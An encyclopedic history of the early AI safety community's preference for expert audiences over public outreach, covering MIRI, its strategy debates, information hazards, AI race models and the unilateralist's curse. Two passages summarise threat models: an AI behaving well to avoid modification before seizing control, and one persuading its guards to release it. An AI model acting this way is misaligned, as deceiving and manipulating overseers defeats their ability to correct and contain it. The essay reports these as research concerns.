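# The early AI safety community's norm against public outreach on AI risk

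## What the norm was and how we know about it

Until about 2023, most people who worked on catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tried to persuade specialists and made little effort to reach anyone else. They wrote for AI researchers, talked privately with donors and executives, and later took jobs in government and at think tanks. Many of them also discouraged colleagues from running campaigns, seeking press coverage or producing popular material about the danger. "The quiet norm" is a convenient label for both habits, preferring expert audiences and discouraging appeals to the general public.

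The norm was a tendency within the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders and writers who have worked on AI risk since about 2000. Nobody could enforce it, and some people ignored it. Much of the network overlaps with the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Rationalists, who gathered around the online forum LessWrong, study how to reason more accurately. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

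### Why some people expect a catastrophe

The worry is that AI systems more capable than people could cause human extinction or something about as bad. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, an appeal to effective altruist donors, attributes humanity's dominance to its skill at reasoning, planning and doing science. If that is right, a machine with far more of the same skill could end that dominance.

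McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and set out the usual story about AI risk. Someone builds a highly capable AI system that pursues goals in the world, but its goals do not quite match what its operators intended. Researchers call the problem of making them match "alignment". The system may behave well for a time so that nobody modifies it. It then tries to take control of the world, because control would help it achieve almost any goal. Seven experts accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly disagreed with it. Some worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence.

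A brief account of AI risk sounds like the plot of a film. People who believed in the risk knew this, and it made many of them wary of describing it to strangers.

### The organisations

A handful of bodies come up throughout the history of the norm:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name of the Singularity Institute.
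- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others started in 2014, makes research grants and organises open letters.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and supports local groups for the effective altruism movement.
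- 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers, and has long placed AI risk at or near the top of its list of problems.
- Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance, has been the largest funder of the field. It now goes by Coefficient Giving, the name that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) uses for it.

### Four audiences

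Outreach can be a lecture to twenty machine-learning researchers or a television advertisement, and the norm treated these very differently. It therefore helps to separate outreach by audience, into AI researchers, wealthy or powerful individuals, officials and the general public.

AI researchers were the first audience, and MIRI barely regarded talking to them as outreach. In its review of 2013, MIRI reserved the word "outreach" for general efforts and left approaches to specific researchers to another instalment. The instalment on research, MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), counts four explanatory and strategic papers as research output. Effective altruists drew a similar line. *Longtermists should work on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes communications among its suggested careers, but specifies that these be "to targeted public such as the ML community" (people who work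 in machine learning).

Private approaches to wealthy or powerful people, including donors and the heads of AI companies, were also acceptable. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher whom McLean interviewed, said that the field mostly played an "inside game", in which its members joined or advised the companies causing the problem and tried to make them more careful. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause in AI development, described the same strategy to McLean more harshly, as "elite shady back-room deals" by which people hoped to reach powerful positions in the companies and so influence the values of the first AI system to match humans in general ability.

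The norm left room for quiet work with government officials, but for years many of its followers saw little point in it. According to McLean, most people in AI safety long considered government a dead end and hoped that technical researchers would solve the problem themselves. Jamie Bernardi, another interviewee, attributed this to rationalists' mistrust of governments and a lack of faith that large groups can coordinate. Yet quiet work with officials did not violate the norm the way a street protest did, and it grew. By late 2025, the news site Transformer described a movement with members in government and at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* still summed up the movement's history as work "mostly behind the scenes".

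The discouragement applied in full to the general public, meaning people with no professional role in AI or policy. Even MIRI's talks to what it regarded as a general audience reached a fairly narrow group. MIRI's *2013 in Review* guesses, from memory, that the year's general-audience talks drew about 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford, 20 at Facebook, and 40 and 15 at the software companies Quixey and Heroku. These were students and programmers, many of whom might plausibly have gone on to work on AI.

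### What people did, and what they told others not to do

The norm first appeared in how people spent their time. MIRI (2013) announced in April of that year that it would "put less effort into public outreach", a decision it reached after months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. Individual researchers made the same choice without announcing it. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, from October 2023, Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, complained that researchers wrote papers which people read but did not really understand, and that few researchers invested in learning to write. He argued that unless researchers expect to be at the keyboard when someone builds a dangerous system, their work can matter only through other people's understanding of it. The LessWrong contributor jacobjacob, who hosted and published the conversation, brought Elmore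 and Miles together because he could not decide what to think of protests.

People who did produce popular material had to meet a high standard, which they often set for themselves. Miles would release a video only if it was the best available on its topic, at least in some respect or for some audience. Such a standard keeps out bad explanations but also most beginners, so a field that applies it will have very few popularisers.

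Discouragement of others is harder to document because it mostly happened in conversation. Elmore told Miles that the community was "so kneejerk against" advocacy that she felt like an outsider when she took it up. Some acquaintances warned her that protesting might corrupt her because it was too much fun. She replied that it had not been fun at all. Others sent her advice on how to run a protest but would not run one themselves. Asked what stood in the way of advocacy, she said people feared that AI companies would dislike the protests and might not hire those who took part. She did not know how well-founded those fears were. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at the research group Social Change Lab, met a similar attitude as an outsider. She told Transformer that some people on the technical and policy side are "very rude and dismissive, frankly, about public involvement".

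Some of this resistance was a gut feeling rather than an argument. Miles admitted to feeling that "advocacy is dumb", since a slogan on a placard is nearly always too simple to be true. He compared careful reasoning to making semiconductors in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. Both may be valuable skills, but he doubted that one person could do both without the politics contaminating the reasoning. He said that someone who argues to win starts to phrase things for effect, then forgets why, and ends up believing the distorted version. Elmore thought rationalists were too anxious about such contamination. Miles guessed that many LessWrong readers shared his reaction, and Elmore said she had sensed it in a lot of people, though few had expressed it so clearly.

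Funding probably followed the same pattern, although the evidence is weaker. After ChatGPT appeared, supporters of advocacy complained that Open Philanthropy did not seem to fund some of the main groups doing it, and asked why. An employee, speaking personally, conceded that Open Philanthropy had published less of its thinking on the subject than would be ideal. Some of the groups were new, so the complaint is weak evidence of how a funder would have treated a similar proposal in 2016.

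### The reasons people gave

Defenders of the norm offered several reasons for it, and different people gave weight to different ones:

- Campaigners with a strange and alarming message might look like cranks, and damage the reputation of researchers who shared their concern.
- Warnings also advertise. News that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is possible and very powerful might set companies and governments racing to build it.
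- Publicity might lead reckless or malicious people to ideas that they would otherwise have overlooked.
- The argument might lose its qualifications as it passed from person to person, until most of the public knew only a crude version.
- One political party might adopt the cause, and its opponents would then reject it.

### Exceptions

Miles is the best-known exception. He started his YouTube channel on AI safety in 2017, and in the conversation with Elmore he recalled that "for a long time I was the only one doing it". This baffled him, because he considered AI safety the most interesting and most important subject in the world. Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021) introduced him as a science communicator focused on AI safety in May 2021, before the change of course in 2023. The podcast *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube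 host)* (2024) reports that by March 2024 he had 145,000 subscribers and his most popular video had about 600,000 views. It also credits him with educating people who now do technical research and policy work. His videos therefore also brought people into the field, which may be one reason why the community welcomed them.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist with roots in effective altruism, began writing about AI risk and related subjects for the news site Vox in 2018. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *The Precipice* (2020), by his FHI colleague Toby Ord, reached many readers outside universities. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small non-profit, has been devoted entirely to informing the public since 2021. In a comment on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, the group's founder counted four opinion pieces in *TIME* and about 35 other media pieces in six countries.

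MIRI continued to address the public after its 2013 decision. That year its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, reviewed *Our Final Invention*, a popular book about AI risk by the documentary maker James Barrat, for a technology website. MIRI reported that the review received about 8,500 page views within a month, and traced at least 20 sales of the book to it.

These cases show that the norm was not strict. A capable writer or film-maker could speak to the public about AI risk and keep the community's respect. But hardly anyone encouraged others to do the same, and there was no organised campaign.

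### How good the evidence is

The preference for expert audiences is well documented. MIRI published its strategy for 2013 while it was carrying it out, and its review of that year soon afterwards. It also recorded and transcribed a January 2014 discussion of strategy between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later of Open Philanthropy. These sources predate ChatGPT, so knowledge of how the public reacted to it could not have influenced them. However, they record only one small organisation's choices about its own work, including its decision to do less outreach, and do not show that it asked others to do the same.

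Historians have to rely mainly on what participants said from 2022 onwards, especially after ChatGPT's release that November, for evidence that people discouraged others from public outreach. By then the public had turned out to be more receptive than many had expected, and past caution was easy to regret. People who had always wanted to campaign had a reason to remember opposition, while those who had kept quiet had a reason to remember good arguments for doing so.

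Three of the sources also rely partly on the same person's account. Elmore is one of McLean's 17 interviewees, she spoke with Miles, and Transformer quotes her. Her most direct experience of resistance came after March 2023, when an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* helped push her into advocacy. That experience is good evidence that the norm was still strong that spring. For earlier years, she can mainly report that she deferred to others. She told Miles she was annoyed with herself for taking so long to question the community's feeling that the technical problem was easier than the political one. She knew little about AI and had assumed she must be missing something.

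McLean interviewed more people, and the complaint appears less common in his interviews than the later debate would suggest. He asked each expert whether the community had made big mistakes. Three said it had underestimated the value of winning over the public and passing policy. Nine complained of too much reliance on abstract theory, eight complained of insularity, and four thought some voices in the community were putting people off with views that were too extreme or weird. McLean warns that these are minimum counts, because not every topic came up in every interview. He also chose his interviewees partly for diversity of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, so MIRI had no chance to answer the criticism it received from several interviewees.

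Even participants who agree that there was little outreach disagree about why. Some long-standing members of the community remember active resistance to anything that looked like mass persuasion, while others remember the field being so small that nobody had time for outreach.

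## 2000 to 2014: from public summits to talking mainly to researchers

MIRI sought attention during its first twelve years, when it was called the Singularity Institute. Its official mission in 2000 was to create a safe, self-improving AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, but it did not have the staff. In 2003 Yudkowsky was still telling a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. It appointed a director in March 2004 and an advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, a month later. In 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, gave talks at Stanford University and at a conference on life extension, and sponsored a gathering of transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology.

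### The Singularity Summits

In 2006 the institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which became its main form of public outreach. Futurists use "the singularity" for the point at which machines become smarter than people and begin to transform the world. MIRI's web page *Singularity Summit* put the usual attendance at over 800. The institute's description of itself, which the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA circulated before a talk by institute staff, gives about 1,000 and lists coverage in *TIME*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*. Both figures come from the institute.

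The speakers included the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers, the AI researcher Peter Norvig and the chief technology officer of Intel. One talk in 2012 covered the poor record of past AI forecasts, and another covered training people to reason better. So the Summit was about the future in general, and an attendee could easily have left excited about AI and not especially worried. It was also a place to meet investors, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early backer, at the 2010 Summit.

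The institute's advocacy did win over some important people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, discussed the institute with Holden Karnofsky by telephone in May 2011. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research. He thought its most important contribution, "by far", was to have pointed out the problem, and said it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He went on to help found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University and FLI, two of the organisations to which MIRI later left public outreach.

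### Why MIRI stopped

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches courses on new technology. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute had spent 12 years largely on building a movement, to gain support for its mission and a pool of potential researchers. He wrote that the pool was now large enough for the institute to hire from, if it could find the money. His slogan was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that has humane values and keeps them as it improves itself. The institute also agreed to change its name, so that people would stop confusing it with the buyer, and became MIRI. In its press release, Singularity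 University (2012) described the institute as moving to a "more research-focused organization".

Muehlhauser presented public outreach as largely finished, not as a mistake. The timing was partly due to chance. MIRI later explained that it had provisionally decided to cut outreach in mid-2012, when it began negotiating over Singularity University's offer to buy the Summit, and that it would have kept running the Summit if the sale had fallen through. There was no Summit in 2013, and at the start of 2014 Singularity University had still not scheduled another.

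MIRI gave two reasons for its April 2013 decision to do less public outreach. It was not clear that more talks and articles would achieve much beyond what the earlier ones had, and other organizations could now do outreach better. FHI at Oxford had increased its own outreach and CSER was starting to do the same, both with the prestige of an elite university, which MIRI could not match. MIRI pointed to the press coverage CSER had received in November 2012, which included headlines about Cambridge academics planning to assess the danger of killer robots.

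Neither reason implies that telling the public about AI risk is harmful. A charity that leaves a task to better-placed colleagues presumably wants them to do it. MIRI's 2013 decision meant that the best-known organisation in the field no longer saw public outreach as its job. But its published plans expressed no hostility to outreach, so citing the decision as the moment when the community turned against outreach misreads it.

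MIRI turned to mathematics instead, partly to avoid having to persuade anyone. Arguments about the long-term future of AI rest on assumptions that many academics reject, but a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting them, simply because it is interesting. Within hours of posting a draft result on its blog, MIRI received a comment from Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

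### What MIRI's outreach achieved in 2013

MIRI reviewed the results in January 2014, in a self-assessment that its author called personal and qualitative. The author distinguished two kinds of outreach. Direct outreach tells people about MIRI's central concern, how to control a superintelligence (a system that far outperforms people at most intellectual tasks). Indirect outreach introduces them to related ideas, such as effective altruism, rationality or global catastrophes in general, which might make the central concern easier to understand later.

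MIRI had deliberately done little direct outreach that year, and the numbers were small:

| Direct outreach in 2013 | What MIRI counted |
| --- | --- |
| Main website | 28,613 unique visitors a month, against 14,843 for its predecessor |
| Three smaller websites | 2,336, 129 and 50 unique visitors a month |
| Newsletter | 9,152 subscribers in January, 10,024 in December |
| Six general talks | About 195 people in all, including 50 at the Effective Altruism Summit |
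| Relaunch event and book launch | About 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of MIRI |
| Two ebooks | 1,379 purchases of one, at least 1,240 downloads of the other |
| Two reviews of *Our Final Invention* | At least 80 purchases of the book |

The six talks together reached about a quarter as many people as a single Summit. MIRI invited several major journalists to each of its two events, but no major story resulted. The talks at the Effective Altruism Summit led to some donations, but MIRI had no specific evidence that any of the others had helped, beyond keeping it in touch with people it already knew. Networking events did worst. MIRI staff tried several ways of presenting the control of superintelligence to new people there, and the author judged that these attempts had negligible value.

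Indirect outreach looked better. MIRI kept Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning, and gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. When someone first did something useful for MIRI, such as donating or contributing research, the reviewer would typically ask how that person had become involved, and trace the story back to the first contact. The most common answer was the Harry Potter story, followed by the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning for general readers.

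The author also guessed from web traffic that 100 to 400 people a month were finishing the paperback and going online for the rest. The paperback breaks off in the middle of chapter 17, and visitors to the story's website opened that chapter unusually often.

This is a weak basis for giving up on the public. MIRI did not report how many people the author had asked, and an organisation of its size cannot have gained many new donors and researchers in a year. The question also went only to people who had already helped. A popular story will often turn up in their answers even if it moved just one reader in ten thousand, and nobody counted the readers who did nothing. Direct outreach had hardly been tried, and a talk to a few programmers at Facebook is little evidence of what a newspaper campaign might do.

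MIRI's measure of success matters even more. MIRI counted donations and research contributions because those were what it needed. This measure would not have captured a voter who became uneasy about AI, or an official who remembered the argument five years later. The one comparison that seems informative, between the Effective Altruism Summit and the other talks, is also flawed, because effective altruists go to such events partly to find out where to give their money. The author conceded that the value of direct outreach was hard to measure, and noted that MIRI was gathering much more data, which might overturn the conclusions. MIRI nevertheless planned to do less direct outreach and more indirect outreach in 2014. One of the few exceptions was helping to promote Nick Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*, which the author still classed as outreach to researchers because the book was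 a scholarly monograph.

### Inferential distance and the wrong audience

MIRI attributed the poor results to inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the speaker's conclusion. A warning about a new strain of flu needs hardly any steps, because everybody knows that flu spreads and can kill. In 2013 the case for AI risk needed several. A listener first had to accept that machines might become much smarter than people. The next step was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. The listener also had to see why power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal. The last step was that human values are complicated, so a machine with nearly the right goal might still bring about a worthless future. Someone who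 hears all of this in one evening is likely to reject at least one step, and therefore the conclusion.

Experts could also balk at the argument. In a strategy discussion from October 2013, which MIRI (2014) recorded and published, Yudkowsky described talking to someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on a relevant branch of logic. The conversation soon stuck on why anyone would want an AI's goals to stay fixed. The logician gave what Yudkowsky considered the standard answer, that humanity will build its children and they will go their own way and make the galaxy wonderful. If a logician at MIT could not follow the argument in one conversation, then inferential distance is a reason to explain it slowly to everyone, and a reason to favour experts only in so far as they have more time to listen.

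MIRI also believed that its early publicity had attracted the wrong people. In its first years Yudkowsky had appealed directly for help with controlling superintelligence. Some useful people responded, but the appeal selected for interest in future technology, and many of those who came reasoned badly about the subject. When Yudkowsky set out a basic argument, the replies were, according to MIRI, typically like "the output of a free association task". He wrote the Sequences and the Harry Potter story in response. These attracted people who wanted to improve their own thinking, and MIRI found that such people were more likely to do something useful when they eventually heard about AI risk.

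This argument is probably partly right. A conference named after the singularity will attract enthusiasts for the singularity, and an organisation that wants half a dozen researchers should care how well its recruits think. But the argument concerns recruitment, and people can support a safety law without being able to defend the orthogonality thesis, just as they can support clean air without knowing chemistry. The filter also had a drawback that MIRI did not discuss in its review. People who come to a cause mainly through one man's essays and fiction tend to share his assumptions, and insularity later became one of the most common complaints that AI safety experts made about their own community.

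Inferential distance has also shrunk since then. From late 2022 anyone could talk to a capable AI system, and the idea of very intelligent machines stopped sounding like science fiction. The later steps of the argument are still as disputable as they were.

### The expectation of a sudden breakthrough

MIRI's indifference to public opinion makes more sense given how Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to arrive. Suppose a program becomes slightly better than its programmers at designing AI. It improves its own design, and the improved version is better at finding the next improvement. If the first improvement takes a hundred days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of improvements will fit into two hundred days. Yudkowsky called this runaway process "Foom". Nobody knew whether it would happen, because improvements might get harder to find faster than the program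 got better at finding them.

On this view the decisive project could be small, because once the process began the AI would do most of the improving itself. It could also come with little warning. In MIRI's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky described self-improving AI as something that could come "out of left field" relative to current events. He had told the October meeting that he did not expect a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on a chart, and that he would be much more optimistic about civilisation's chances if he did.

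If he was right, public opinion hardly mattered. People usually demand regulation after they have seen something go wrong, and here the first serious accident would leave no chance to regulate afterwards. A government could not easily restrain a small team that it did not know about. The outcome would depend on whether the first people to build the machine had already worked out how to make it safe, so the useful preparation was to find a few exceptionally able researchers and pay them to solve that problem. At the October meeting, Yudkowsky described MIRI's mission as "just go do it". He added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement, so long as whichever project succeeded took safety far more seriously than any existing one did.

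Others at MIRI were less sure. Muehlhauser said his expectations were more spread out than Yudkowsky's. He thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He granted that it was quite reasonable to ask how a team at a non-profit could build a safe AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one.

AI development since 2013 is strong evidence against the small-team scenario. The most capable systems have come from a few companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. These companies have released a long series of products, each somewhat better than the last, which hundreds of millions of people use. They need customers, investors, electricity and planning permission, so the public and its representatives have many ways to influence them. The technology also surprised Yudkowsky. Nearly all the progress that later alarmed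 the public came from neural networks. When they came up in October 2013, Yudkowsky remarked that they were still around "but they lost, right?" Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, replied that they were the hottest thing around.

The expectation of a sudden jump has not been fully tested, because it concerns what happens once AI systems do most AI research themselves. Such a jump is still possible, but it would now follow years of visible progress, which have given the public time to form opinions and governments time to act. This undermines the case for ignoring them.

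### What outsiders advised

The October meeting took place because Karnofsky and two friends kept telling each other that MIRI had a bad strategy. The friends were Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained. He believed it needed a large and diverse community of brilliant academics, and that MIRI should try to turn it into "a field like string theory". He recommended that MIRI spend less effort on whichever academics happened to take an interest and more on people who worked on AI, to convince them that the danger was real and persuade them to be careful and to help.

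This puzzled Muehlhauser, who considered engaging academics a large part of his job. The two sides differed mainly over which academics to approach and how. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, since researchers can turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky believed MIRI would have to do at least half the work on a problem before anyone else would take it up. He also had a deeper worry about Karnofsky's plan, because he could not imagine a world where everyone knew how to build a safe AI but nobody had known, five years earlier, how to build an unsafe one.

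They disagreed most plainly about whether people in power could be won over. Karnofsky said that once a technology has implications for national security, it is "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up". Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain the problem to politicians. He ranked threats from easiest to hardest for people to grasp as asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI, and he thought governments stopped understanding somewhere after engineered viruses. Amodei replied that NASA took asteroids seriously, and that he believed DARPA, the American military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. In the summary of disagreements that MIRI published with the transcript, Karnofsky and Amodei hold that it is relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety "with useful action", and Yudkowsky holds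 that it is hard.

They returned to the subject in January 2014. Yudkowsky said a modern president would not read a letter like the one Einstein sent Roosevelt in 1939 about nuclear chain reactions. Karnofsky thought society had become better at noticing strange problems as it grew richer. Politicians did start to listen about a decade later, which supports Karnofsky on that point, but it is much more doubtful whether they have taken useful action.

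Karnofsky's broader criticism was that MIRI was too sure of its picture of the future. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he said that people who try to visualise where everything is going have a really bad track record. Yudkowsky asked whether they disagreed only because they imagined AI developing differently, and Karnofsky thought this was possible. The criticism also applies to outreach, because a strategy that dismisses the public on the basis of one scenario leaves few alternatives if that scenario is wrong.

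Yet none of the outsiders at the October meeting urged MIRI to address the general public, and Karnofsky's summary of the January conversation contains no advice on the subject. He wanted MIRI to talk to more experts and to powerful people. The critics of MIRI's strategy therefore shared its preference for expert audiences, and Karnofsky soon had far more influence than MIRI over which projects received money.

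In June 2014, MIRI said in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* that it would reduce public outreach further and leave most of it to FHI, CSER, FLI, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others such as James Barrat. It reported that the university groups had been substantially successful with the public, helped by their affiliations and impressive advisory boards. Because of this and Russell's conversations at conferences, AI researchers were beginning to ask what technical work they and their students could do. MIRI was already preparing an answer, and took their interest as confirmation that it had been right to concentrate on research. Their interest is at least as good an argument for outreach, since it came partly from other people continuing to talk to the public.

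## From 2011: the argument that attention itself is dangerous

MIRI cut back its public outreach because it expected little from more talks and articles. Around the same time, several people at MIRI and FHI worked out an argument that outreach could do harm even if the warning was true and the audience believed it. Warning people about a machine that could decide who rules the world also advertises the machine to those who want that power.

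### Data, ideas and attention

The vocabulary for this argument came from Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or helps someone cause it. The definition goes back at least to a draft by Bostrom (2009).

Bostrom distinguished several ways information can be dangerous, three of which matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help. One example was the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and proof that such a bomb works may be enough to make others try.

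An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has far more options than time to explore them. If a country's experts constantly discuss how to defend it against viruses, an attacker may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. The better the experts are at finding the country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their discussions are to the attacker.

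A general warning about AGI contains almost no dangerous data, since nobody can use it to build an AGI system. The idea of AGI was not new either, because novelists and film-makers had been imagining such machines for decades. The case for silence therefore rested almost entirely on the danger of drawing attention to AGI. This claim is hard to test because there is no specific secret whose spread anyone could trace.

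Bostrom listed the possible harms of true information without estimating how common they were or weighing them against the benefits. He did not recommend silence, and thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. He also warned that clumsy suppression backfires. An adversary who notices that others are hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He added that restrictions on information have often served special interests, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

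Bostrom also gave the warning himself in the same paper, which describes machines more intelligent than people as an existential risk and explains how one might persuade its human guards to release it. He evidently thought this safe to publish in a philosophy journal, which few military leaders were likely to read.

### A warning that is also an advertisement

Bostrom's typology supports the case against publicising AGI only if competition makes the technology more dangerous. Shulman (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, explained why it might. A country that gives its AI systems more computing power can run them faster than human thought, or run many copies. This speeds up its research, but people can no longer supervise the systems in detail. A country that refuses to take this risk falls behind. Shulman concluded that the countries with the most optimistic estimates of the risk,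 or the most cavalier attitudes to it, would be more likely to take the lead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first AI, which will transform the world. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and taking fewer improves its chance of finishing first. The authors solved for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. According to the abstract, which Armstrong also posted to LessWrong as *AI arms race*, extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

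Surprisingly, risk in the model also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to gamble. This result is easy to misapply to outreach, but it concerns knowledge of capabilities, not knowledge of how dangerous AI is. The result about the number of teams is more relevant. A warning that tempts one more serious competitor into the race does harm unless it also makes the existing competitors careful enough to compensate.

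Two months later, Tomasik (2013) drew the conclusion for outreach in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first, and that hostility between them would make them take more risks. He therefore saw international cooperation as a possible priority for charities, but cautioned against popularising the arms-race argument too openly "lest we accelerate the race".

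The fullest version of this argument appeared in December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) advised people who expected AGI before 2030 not to publicise the risk to the general public. He wrote that it is difficult to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, and that governments have a worrying record of building powerful technologies regardless of the danger. He put only a 60% probability on this advice being better for people who expected AGI before 2030 than for those who expected it later.

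The half of the warning about AI's power is also easier to understand than the half about losing control of it. Any minister can see the appeal of a machine that out-thinks rival countries, but seeing why its owners might lose control of it requires following several unfamiliar steps that so many of MIRI's listeners had failed to follow. Someone who hears or remembers only half the argument will probably be left with the half about power.

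The replies to simeon_c include a rare written example of discouragement. Karl von Wendt, a science-fiction writer about to publish a novel about AGI risk, disagreed strongly. He pointed out that Vladimir Putin had already said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would rule the world. Anyone able to build AGI was presumably trying already, he argued, so talking about the danger could only help. In particular, it might make people less inclined to treat those who build ever more powerful systems as heroes.

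simeon_c replied that von Wendt was "deeply wrong" about how much governments knew. At an industry summit two months earlier, hardly anyone had even heard of GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. He guessed that the largest training runs cost no more than $200 million, whereas even France could afford to put $50 billion into AGI. He urged von Wendt not to publish the novel until he had talked to people in industry and policy, because such a book could substantially increase the probability of catastrophe. Von Wendt said he would publish it anyway and doubted that it would have much impact.

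Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, partly agreed with both sides. He was more than 90% confident that Putin was not thinking of AGI when he encouraged schoolchildren to study science. But he found it very unlikely that governments would fail to notice AGI as it approached. He compared it to cyber weapons, where people in the 1990s expected the private sector to lead but states went on to carry out the largest attacks. If Belfield was right, silence could at best delay governments' interest in AGI.

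The community's theorists used the atomic bomb as a precedent. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. The fear turned out to be unfounded, although Bostrom thought it had been reasonable at the time. Rotblat's understanding of the danger was part of the reason he helped to start a race.

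### The unilateralist's curse

Three Oxford philosophers argued that people should not decide alone on matters such as whether to issue a warning that might do harm. They circulated the argument as a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), and later published it in a journal as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

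One of their examples involves twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the planet cools. All twenty may want what is best for the world, but their estimates differ, and the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Auction winners often overpay for the same reason.

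Suppose that a public statement would do harm, and that five people could each make it. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one makes the statement is about 41%. With 20 people it is about 88%. In general, if each of N people has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance rises as the group grows, even if each person is just as careful as before.

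Bostrom and colleagues derived p, the chance that a person judges a harmful action beneficial, from the size of the harm. In their model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, each person has about a 16% chance of judging it beneficial. With four such people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

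Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people become more reluctant to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their information, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If they cannot communicate, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the optimal threshold is about half a standard deviation for two people and a full standard deviation for four. People can still keep their own opinions, as in the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

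The theory gave members of the AI safety community a principled reason to consult each other before saying anything risky, and some evidently did. One LessWrong contributor asked in two private conversations whether to post about AI arms races, and went ahead because the people consulted mostly thought the post would do more good than harm. The contributor wanted a more careful consensus before anyone promoted the idea to governments.

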